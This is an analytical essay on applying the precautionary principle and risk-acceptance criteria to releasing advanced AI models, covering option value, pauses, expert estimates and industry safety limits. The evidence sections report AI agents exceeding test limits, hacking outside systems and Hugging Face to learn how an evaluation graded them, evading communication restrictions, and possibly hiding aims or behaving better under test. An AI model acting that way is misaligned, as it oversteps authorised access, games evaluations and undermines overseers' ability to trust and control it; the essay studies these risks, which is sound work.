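Most defenders of precaution accept that a big enough benefit can justify a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, uses AI research as an example. Most people who know of the warnings about existential risk still welcome the research because it could make roads safer and medical diagnoses better. He proves that it is very hard to write a precautionary rule that allows such trade-offs and remains consistent.

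Suppose a rule requires choosing the safer of two policies only if their chances of catastrophe differ by at least one percentage point. Benefits can outweigh smaller differences. A government has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Small |
| B | 0.7% | Large |
| C | 1.3% | Very large |

The government should prefer B to A, since the difference in risk is only 0.6 points and B's benefits are much larger. For the same reason, it should prefer C to B. But A and C differ in risk by 1.2 points, so it must prefer A to C. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever policy it picks, another is better under the rule. The numbers are only illustrative, as the proof requires only judgments about which catastrophe is more likely.

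A rule could instead ignore any risk below a fixed limit, say 1%. This avoids the circularity but has the same problem as the 5,000 town councils that each approved a chemical. If two chemicals each have a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule lets a regulator approve each one on its own but forbids her to approve both, even if they don't interact.

Stefánsson built on an earlier proof by Martin Peterson. Thomas Boyer-Kassem criticizes that proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* and conjectures that the principle could be a coherent decision rule. By contrast, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values are hard to compare. Defenders of the principle can also reject one of the assumptions, as Steel does and Stefánsson allows. These results don't apply to the Rio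 version, which doesn't rank policies, but they do show that a strict rule for catastrophes can't be softened just by adding an exception for small risks.

### The value of waiting

Precaution often means delay, and one argument for delay doesn't depend on fear of the worst case. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that options that can be undone deserve extra weight when people are uncertain now, may know more later, and have at least one option they can't undo. This extra weight is usually called option value. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still log it next year, but if it clears the forest and then learns what it has lost, it can't get the forest back.

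For example, a technology could be in use for two periods. With probability 0.99 it is safe and yields a benefit of 1 in each period. Otherwise it is unsafe and causes a single loss of 150.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 150 | 0.48 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, and use it only if it is safe | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, and use it anyway | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 | −0.51 |
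| Never use it | 0 | 0 |

Using the technology now is better than never using it, but waiting is better still, provided the wait reveals the truth. Waiting forgoes one period's benefit, worth 0.99 on average, and avoids an expected loss of 1.5. Waiting is still better if the technology would last for 100 periods, because the delay loses the benefit of only one of them.

If people would learn nothing by waiting, it is best for them to act now, because they would face the same gamble later with less time to enjoy the benefits.

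Real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a danger. In this example, waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it detects an unsafe technology at least about two-thirds of the time.

The size of the loss matters too. If the unsafe technology caused a loss of 1.5 instead of 150, and people could then withdraw it, using it now would be worth about 1.97, twice as much as waiting. Trying it would be the least harmful way to find out whether it was safe. If the loss were catastrophic, people would learn that the technology was unsafe too late to act on that knowledge.

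### Pausing AI development

The example suggests judging any proposal to pause AI by whether people will know something at the end of the pause that could change their decision. A pause in which researchers study how to detect misalignment might pass this test, but it probably would not be enough for companies to stop selling new models for six months and then carry on as before.

A pause could also be worthwhile if it made the technology safer without revealing whether it was safe. In the example, a one-period delay would have to cut the chance of disaster from 1% to about a third of 1%. New safety rules could conceivably do this, so the Sanders bill, which would pause advanced AI until such rules are in place, doesn't depend entirely on new scientific knowledge. The Statement on Superintelligence depends at least partly on such knowledge, because one of its conditions for lifting a prohibition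 is a scientific consensus on safety. But a prohibition doesn't fund the research that might produce a consensus, and without that research it could last indefinitely.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for pausing AI development. The scientists who worked with the technology called for the moratorium themselves, and they could study the hazards without first creating the most dangerous organisms. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and they may be unable to learn some of what they need to know from weaker models. If some companies pause and a rival releases an equally dangerous system, the companies that paused will have given up the benefits without avoiding the catastrophe.

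Delay can also do irreversible harm. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke make this point about climate change, since greenhouse gases emitted while countries delay cuts will stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. The deaths of patients during a pause are also permanent. Munthe counts such losses among the downsides of precaution, and thinks they make how long to wait for better information a moral question. A proposal for a pause ought to include an estimate of these losses.

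### The cost to innovation

People who worry about stifling innovation often list what AI could do for medicine. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, mentions faster vaccine development and the breakthrough in predicting protein shapes. But a list of benefits only shows that delay has a downside, which a supporter of precaution can accept.

A more serious version of the objection is that people may have to use a technology to learn how to make it safe. Engineers have made many technologies safer by trial and error, and nobody could have found all the faults in advance. Häggström observed that users keep discovering new abilities in AI models for months after a release. If regulators keep a model in the laboratory until its developers prove it safe, they may be waiting for evidence that only use can provide. Society would then go without the model during the delay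 and learn very little. It would also miss the chance to see how today's models fail while the failures are still small enough to repair, which would leave it less prepared for stronger models.

This is a strong argument for releasing models gradually. It applies to errors such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which developers can detect and correct. It doesn't justify a release that might cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Even for lesser catastrophes, a company could learn a great deal by giving the model to a few thousand supervised users before selling it to everyone. The objection is strongest against a rule that treats every new model as a possible catastrophe, and so delays a thousand harmless products to stop a dangerous one.

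### Precaution in the release case

An Ethics Unwrapped post from around early 2025 concludes that the principle probably won't help people judge AI development. One reason it gives is that experts disagree so much that the evidence may not meet the principle's scientific threshold. This sets the threshold too high. In Hansson's reading, regulators need credible evidence of a danger, which they can have while experts still disagree about its size. If a company's own tests showed its model evading human control, an agency could act on them just as it could act on the pig experiment. The post is more convincing when it adds that people who apply the principle still have to weigh the risks and benefits.

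Under the official version, the regulator's answer depends on the evidence about this model. If there were credible signs of danger, she could require further tests at the company's expense, restrict access in the meantime and set a date for review. Without such signs, she could not hold the model back merely because a catastrophe was conceivable.

Maximin gives a simpler answer: the company should withhold the model, because the worst outcome of releasing it is extinction, while the worst outcome of withholding it appears to be the deaths of 100,000 people it would have saved. However, the case meets Gardiner's conditions only in part. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction is surely unacceptable, but whether it is realistic is disputed. The condition that people care little about what the model could add holds only for some. It may hold for a healthy thirty-year-old who is content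 with life as it is, but not for a patient who will die without a new drug and so has no acceptable minimum to fall back on.

The company might also claim that its model would prevent other disasters, for example by helping doctors stop an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone. If this is plausible, extinction is the worst outcome of both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. This is the conflict between top priorities that Hansson describes, and a principle that required the company to guard against every plausible extinction would fail Steel's consistency test.

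Regulators should ask for the same quality of evidence on both sides. A general hope that AI will one day help against pandemics is not evidence that this model will. The company also has to compare releasing the model now with releasing it later. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a pandemic will end humanity over the next century, and that the model would remove this danger. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, a six-month delay gives up only one two-hundredth of the protection, which adds a 1-in-200,000 chance of extinction.

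Suppose the release itself carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. Under Steel and Bartha's rule, six months of testing would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than a twentieth. If testing could not lower it at all, the same rule, the strictest of those considered here, would require the company to release the model today.

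## Whether AI catastrophe is more than a mere possibility

The 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction in the last example was made up, like the other probabilities in the release case. A company that weighs expected values needs a real probability, or at least a defensible range. It can ignore the risk only if it knows the risk is very small, and to apply Hansson's test of a fair exchange it has to know how much danger it is asking people to bear. Precaution requires less, but a regulator must still point to credible, specific evidence. So a director who thinks an AI catastrophe is merely conceivable could accept most of what defenders of rights and precaution say and still vote to release the model.

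### Arguments from what could happen

A mere possibility argument goes straight from what could happen to what people should do. Hansson distinguishes a negative form, in which nobody should take an action because it can lead to something bad, from a positive form, in which somebody should take it because it can lead to something good. The fears about nanotechnology took the negative form, and the hopes took the positive one.

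Some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down, because he has nothing to gain and could lose his life. Hansson contrasts this with research on tiny devices that would carry a drug to the right organ. They might be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so the mere possibility of harm is a much weaker reason to stop the research.

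Anyone can invent such arguments without limit, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against picking those that support a view one already holds. He proposes two tests.

An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that might help prevent wars. An argument fails the test of alternative causes if the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Some people feared a "nano divide" between people with nanotechnology and people without it, but almost any useful new technology could create a similar divide. An argument that fails either test loses its force, but that doesn't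 always make the opposite conclusion right, because two equally important possibilities may cancel out.

In 2011 Hansson made these tests part of a five-step procedure.

| Step | What it could mean in the release case |
|---|---|
| Search for possibilities that point in different directions | List ways the model could cause a catastrophe and ways it could prevent one |
| Evaluate them scientifically, to make them more specific or refute them | Find out what such models can do and how they behave |
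| Apply the two tests | Ask whether the model could just as plausibly prevent a catastrophe, and whether one is just as plausible without it |
| Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are | Ask whether the danger is new, unlimited in space or time, and disruptive to complex systems |
| Look back from imagined futures | Look for a decision that the directors could defend later |

### The argument for catastrophe

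AI could bring new medicines and perhaps protection against an engineered pandemic. But Häggström claims that it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, that people could do so in the not-too-distant future, and that unless they make sure its goals match human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. If all three claims are true, developers who keep building more capable systems without solving the problem of matching their goals to human values are risking the end of humanity.

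In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a bolder argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways one of these premises could be false.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | Abilities keep improving, and the field attracts a great deal of talent and money |
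| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | The whole world would have to agree, though each country would gain by carrying on |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and people plan to control AI, so its goals will probably conflict with theirs |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable safeguards can be |

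If someone gives each story a 50% chance of coming true when the ones above it have failed, the chance that all four fail is one in 16, or about 6%. For a chance of one in a million, they would have to be about 97% confident in each story. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident. Their "destruction" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, at any time in the next few thousand years, so it covers much more than what most people mean by extinction by AI.

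They also want to shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who would have to explain how humanity will survive. It is reasonable to ask sceptics which story they rely on. But someone could write a similar list for any imaginary machine, and 50% is a high starting probability for a danger nobody has evidence of. The method is useful only if there are independent reasons to take the premises seriously.

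### Evidence about abilities

Häggström's first claim assumes that evolution left humans well short of the highest attainable intelligence, and that thinking is a kind of information processing that computer chips could do as well as brains. Some philosophers doubt that "superintelligence" means anything precise, because intelligence involves many skills that may not add up to a single quantity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that systems of roughly human ability could already threaten humanity. A machine that was extremely good at hacking and persuasion would be dangerous even if nobody could say how intelligent it was overall.

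The second claim, about timing, is more open to dispute. Much depends on whether AI systems can speed up AI research, since each improvement would then help bring about the next. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep improving this way for long. His reasons, as reported in the literature review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), include the physical limits on making chips denser and the declining productivity of research.

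Recent evidence mostly supports Häggström. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thorstad may still be right that growth will slow down before it becomes an explosion, but Häggström's argument requires only that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone knows how to control the systems that have them.

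### Evidence about aims

Two theoretical ideas support the third claim. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine wouldn't become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. This is only a claim about what is possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is a stronger claim, that a sufficiently capable system will probably try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. For example, a machine built to prove theorems would probably try to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't prove any theorems afterward.

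In August 2025, Häggström could already cite experiments in which models behaved in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts. More serious cases followed in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

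Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks what it was told is a practice target isn't clearly pursuing its own aims. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests such behaviour is rare, though its first, smaller search had missed one of the four.

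A misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for what happened at OpenAI. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of the company's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Some agents also used an old wiki to get around restrictions on communicating with one another.

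People disagree about what these incidents mean. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which largely sees a crisis of alignment. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, emphasize that the agents worked together to acquire resources and internet access. That is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, even for a goal as modest as a good test score. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably control what their systems pursue, but much weaker evidence that any system could resist people determined to shut it down.

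### Why reviewers think the present risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, the models may be hiding more than the company believes, or may recognize more often that they are being tested. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

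Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk from older models was low, partly because their abilities were limited.

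These reviews are strong evidence against the claim that the AI products of mid-2026 were likely to kill everybody. They are weaker evidence that the directors' new model in the release case is safe, because it is more capable than anything the company has sold before, and the earlier models may have been safe only because they were less capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

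### The sceptics' case

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil think the academic case for catastrophe is mostly speculation. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and looked for the assumptions that made the papers' scenarios seem plausible. Many papers compared machines with humans as if they were rivals, and treated success in games or on benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable proportion also invoked consciousness or sentience, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it.

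Almost none of the reviewed papers discussed what AI needs in order to develop, such as chips, electricity, investment and political support. In these papers, AI keeps improving by itself. The reviewers also object to precise-looking probabilities, which they think make guesses seem objective and the people who offer them seem like experts. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real troubles of the present, and conclude that policymakers shouldn't prioritize the futures these papers describe.

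The criticism of false precision and the complaint about consciousness are both justified. But Häggström's argument doesn't mention consciousness, and a chess program can beat its opponent without any. The missing material conditions could make catastrophe either more or less likely. A shortage of chips might slow AI development, while competition between companies might lead them to release systems they don't understand.

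The review also covers only journal papers that Bareis and colleagues found in two academic databases in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026. They reasonably ask authors to tie speculation to robust premises and empirical evidence. Developers and outside testers have since produced some of that evidence, but most of it appears in technical reports that such a search would miss.

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, is a different sort of sceptic. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI wiping out humanity. This ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the danger of AI wiping out humanity is negligible.

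### What experts estimate

| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, on another occasion (April 2024) | "The existential threat", with no date given | Over 50% |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | AI causes human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Häggström (August 2025) | The current course of AI development wipes out humanity | At least 10% |
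| Subject experts in a forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction this century | About 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction this century | About 0.4% |
| Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini | Misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AI agents built on language models advance | About 0.05% |

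Hinton's figures come from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Hubinger's from Franzen, and the lowest from Bareis and colleagues. The highest estimate is about a thousand times the lowest, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different events over different periods. *The Problem* itself gives a conditional forecast, that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone could agree with that and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to stop anyone from building it.

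Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and Hinton's two answers differ by at least a factor of five. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to work on its dangers and to publish an estimate. Surveying a wider group can reduce this selection bias, but Saeri and colleagues asked experts about catastrophes that could fall far short of extinction.

Averaging these figures and using the result in an expected-value calculation would wrongly treat it as a measurement. The figures still carry some weight, because several of the people who give high estimates know the technology well, and Hubinger works for a company that sells it. Their estimates are a reason for regulators to examine the evidence carefully, but they can't replace it.

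### Could AI just as easily save everyone?

If "AI could kill everyone" is only a possibility, then "AI could save everyone" is an equally good reply, and the argument against building AI fails Hansson's test of alternative effects. The argument passes only if its supporters have more specific evidence than the other side. The observed behaviour of AI agents provides some evidence, but only for some of the steps that would lead to extinction. The company could respond with its own evidence, such as a vaccine the model had helped design.

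The two possibilities are also linked. An AI system powerful enough to protect humanity from every other danger would probably be powerful enough to threaten it, so the benefit depends on getting the system's aims right. This weakens the case for giving up advanced AI forever and gives us more reason to solve the problem of aims first.

The test of alternative causes gives different results for different dangers. Inequality between people with and without AI is much like the nano divide, and almost any valuable technology could produce similar inequality. Terrorists could try to make a biological weapon without AI, so only the extra danger a model adds can be attributed to AI. Misalignment is more specific to AI, because a reactor or a virus can't make plans to get around the people trying to contain it.

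An argument can pass this test for AI in general but fail it for a particular model. If a rival is about to sell an equally dangerous system, a catastrophe may be nearly as plausible whether or not the company goes ahead with its own.

### A comparison with grey goo

In the grey goo scenario, tiny self-replicating robots multiply until they have consumed everything around them. Hansson uses it as an example of a danger too implausible to justify precautions, and contrasts it with the suspicion that nanoparticles harm people's health. Nanoparticles exist, and the known effects of asbestos make it reasonable to suspect them. But there are serious doubts about whether anyone could build such robots.

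Twenty years ago, the argument about AI would have looked rather similar to the one about grey goo. Now large companies are trying to build extremely capable AI, their systems improve every few months, and some of those systems have already evaded restrictions. Nothing comparable has happened with self-replicating robots. But the last stage of the AI argument, in which a system defeats all human attempts to stop it, still resembles grey goo, because nobody has observed anything close to it.

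Hansson's marks of seriousness are less helpful here, because they show how much would be at stake if the danger were real but don't make it any more likely to be real. Grey goo, for example, would have the same three features as powerful AI. Powerful AI would be new, since people have no experience of sharing the world with something more capable than themselves. The damage might have no limit in space or time, because software can spread around the world in minutes and extinction is permanent. AI could also disrupt complex systems such as financial markets and power grids.

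In the last step, the directors imagine looking back on their decision from several futures and ask whether they could defend it in each, given what they knew at the time. Suppose they release the model after a few routine tests and it causes a disaster. If they had known about the incidents of 2026, they could hardly justify the release to the survivors. Suppose instead they hold the model back for six months and it turns out to have been safe. Patients who went without treatment would have a legitimate grievance, but the directors could answer it much better if they had spent those months on tests that might have revealed a danger.

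### What would settle the question

The physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had a much more tractable problem. A fire in the air could spread only if reactions between nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas lost it. The physicists estimated both rates, using assumptions that favoured ignition, and found that the losses were still larger. They still wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". The version of their report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, a year after the first test, though physicists had also examined the question before the test.

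Häggström notices similar language in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and then called for more research. But the two conclusions rested on very different evidence. No known equation connects a model's training to the aims it will have. Unlike nitrogen, an AI model may also recognize a test and behave better during it.

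For this reason, Häggström considers much of today's safety testing circular. Testers can trust their results only if the model is unable or not inclined to deceive them, which is one of the things they are testing. They must also run the model and interact with it before they know whether that is safe. He goes too far when he calls such tests "strictly speaking" useless, because a failed test still reveals a problem, and testers can check their methods on models whose faults they already know.

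*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods of measurement. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on alignment tests is well aligned or has only learned to do well on them. Outsiders also can't check much of what companies know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

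Some results would still change a reasonable person's mind. The sceptics' position would be much stronger if several generations of increasingly capable agents cheated less and less when given the same opportunities. It would also be stronger if progress stalled for years despite heavy investment. If a model, without being trained to, hid an aim throughout testing and acted on it after release, few people could keep calling misalignment speculative.

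The company could test its detection methods without waiting for any of this. One team could secretly train harmful aims into some copies of its model, and a second team could try to identify those copies. Suppose the second team caught half of them and never raised a false alarm. If the directors thought there was a 10% chance that their own model had a harmful aim, a clean result from the same team would lower that chance only to about 5%.

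## How much risk is acceptable, counted over how many decisions

Even if the directors arrived at a risk estimate they trusted, whether 5% or one in a million, they would still have to decide whether it was low enough. In older industries, regulators settle this in advance with an acceptance criterion, a limit on how much risk an activity may carry. Unlike a *de minimis* limit, it applies to a risk that somebody has already examined.

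### What older industries accept

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they may take cost into account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the aviation and nuclear limits as criteria that limit risk directly, based on both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

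The aviation figure is a share of a larger total. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they divided that rate by a hundred, which gave each kind of failure a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Passengers care about the total, and a limit on each kind of failure is useful only because it keeps the total down.

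Limits that protect the public usually apply to one person's chance of dying in a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) recounts how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for nuclear power because people normally accept about that much risk in daily life. European regulators have since become stricter. A review by Denmark's environment agency (Danish EPA, 2009) finds a consensus that the risk to members of the public should be below 1 in a million. Constant exposure at that level shortens a person's life by about a day, compared with 117 days at Starr's limit, according to *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from TU Delft. The Netherlands also adopted the 1-in-a-million limit, but *Coping rationally with risks*, a report by the Dutch government institute RIVM, reports that meeting it has not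 always been feasible.

A limit on individual risk doesn't take into account how many people an accident could kill at once. A gas depot that meets the limit will still meet it after a developer builds flats for 500 people next door. Engineers therefore also consider societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. Starr drew the distinction in terms of how a society values harm. On his individual scale, one person being disabled for a year is worse than 365 people being disabled for a day each, though the total number of days is the same.

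To assess societal risk, engineers plot an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, it shows how many accidents a year (F) they expect to kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the curve should stay below it. The Dutch and British limits have different slopes:

Dutch line: F = 0.001 / N²

British line: F = 0.01 / N

Dutch officials first developed their line for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas. Britain's Health and Safety Executive specified only one point on its line, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The rest of the British line is drawn by making the frequency limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The last row of the table extends both lines to everyone on Earth, only as an illustration.

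| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | British limit per year | British limit divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 80 billion |

The gap comes mostly from the slopes. If an accident would kill ten times as many people, the British line allows it a tenth as often, which is consistent with weighing harms by expected value. The Dutch line allows it a hundredth as often, to add caution about large accidents. For a depot that could kill ten people, the two limits differ by a factor of 100. For extinction, they differ by a factor of 80 billion. Taking a limit for the release case from one of these curves therefore means choosing a slope, and accident records from gas depots can't show which slope is right for extinction.

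No developer could show that it met either figure, so both would amount to a ban. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, 8,000 times as often as even the British line would allow. The lines also ignore an installation's benefits. This may be reasonable for gas depots, which all have similar benefits, but less so for a model that might cure diseases.

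The exercise does suggest how far a casual attitude to AI would depart from ordinary safety practice. A regulator who relaxed the British line by a factor of a million would allow a 1-in-800,000 chance of extinction per year. A single release with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction would carry 80 times that annual limit.

### What AI developers and lawmakers use instead

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses these commitments, which let companies use estimates of risk, a model's abilities or other factors. Most companies chose abilities and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards.

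These thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the result, and applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had no threshold, having dropped the category in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

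Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit. For each kind of attack, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the average harm per success. She calculates this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the total becomes $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. The analyst then adjusts for how the company releases the model. She assigns more harm to published weights, the numbers that make up a model, than to supervised access, because anyone can copy the weights and remove the safeguards.

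The method is sensible, but the inputs are poor. Anterola and colleagues could express only one of the three dangers as an amount of harm, and only roughly. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, and described their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a limit. For AI systems that automate AI research, they based the threshold on whether a model speeds up progress rather than on expected harm.

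American state laws also omit the frequency that an acceptance criterion needs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The British criterion for societal risk uses nearly the same number of deaths but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American definitions also put a model that might kill 60 people in the same category as one that might kill everybody.

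### Why a limit on ability is not a limit on risk

A model's abilities show how much harm it could help cause, but the likely harm also depends on who can use it, what they want and how well other people can defend themselves. Suppose two models are equally good at designing pathogens. One company gives a few vetted laboratories access to its model, while another publishes its model's weights. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second creates a much greater risk.

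Ziosi and colleagues point out that some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, don't show up at all in tests of a model's performance. The danger from misalignment depends on a model's aims as well as its abilities. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer normally adds safeguards and carries on. An acceptance criterion would limit the risk that remains after those safeguards are added.

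Developers still have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities before release, while nobody knows how to calculate its risk well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power. A nuclear engineer starts from a disaster such as a damaged reactor core, traces it back to the equipment and operator failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. This works if she can list the ways the plant might fail. A general-purpose AI model operates in far more varied settings, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper finds no agreement on the best way to model AI risks. Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. A regulator who demanded a risk below one in a million might be told that it lay somewhere between one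 in a billion and one in a hundred.

Capability thresholds also let a company avoid stating how many deaths it is willing to risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers have taken over both jobs. They write mainly about military AI and consider existential risk speculative, but their objection applies equally to a company that takes extinction seriously but sets its own limit on the risk.

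Many developers ask only how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which they call its marginal risk. The baseline may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is 0.1 percentage points riskier than the one before, each looks harmless, but the twentieth new model carries 2 percentage points more risk than the original. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so the risk can't rise from one system to the next.

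### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, is one of the few people to have put a figure on the risk of extinction he would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), he defined a person's "Faust parameter", named after the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

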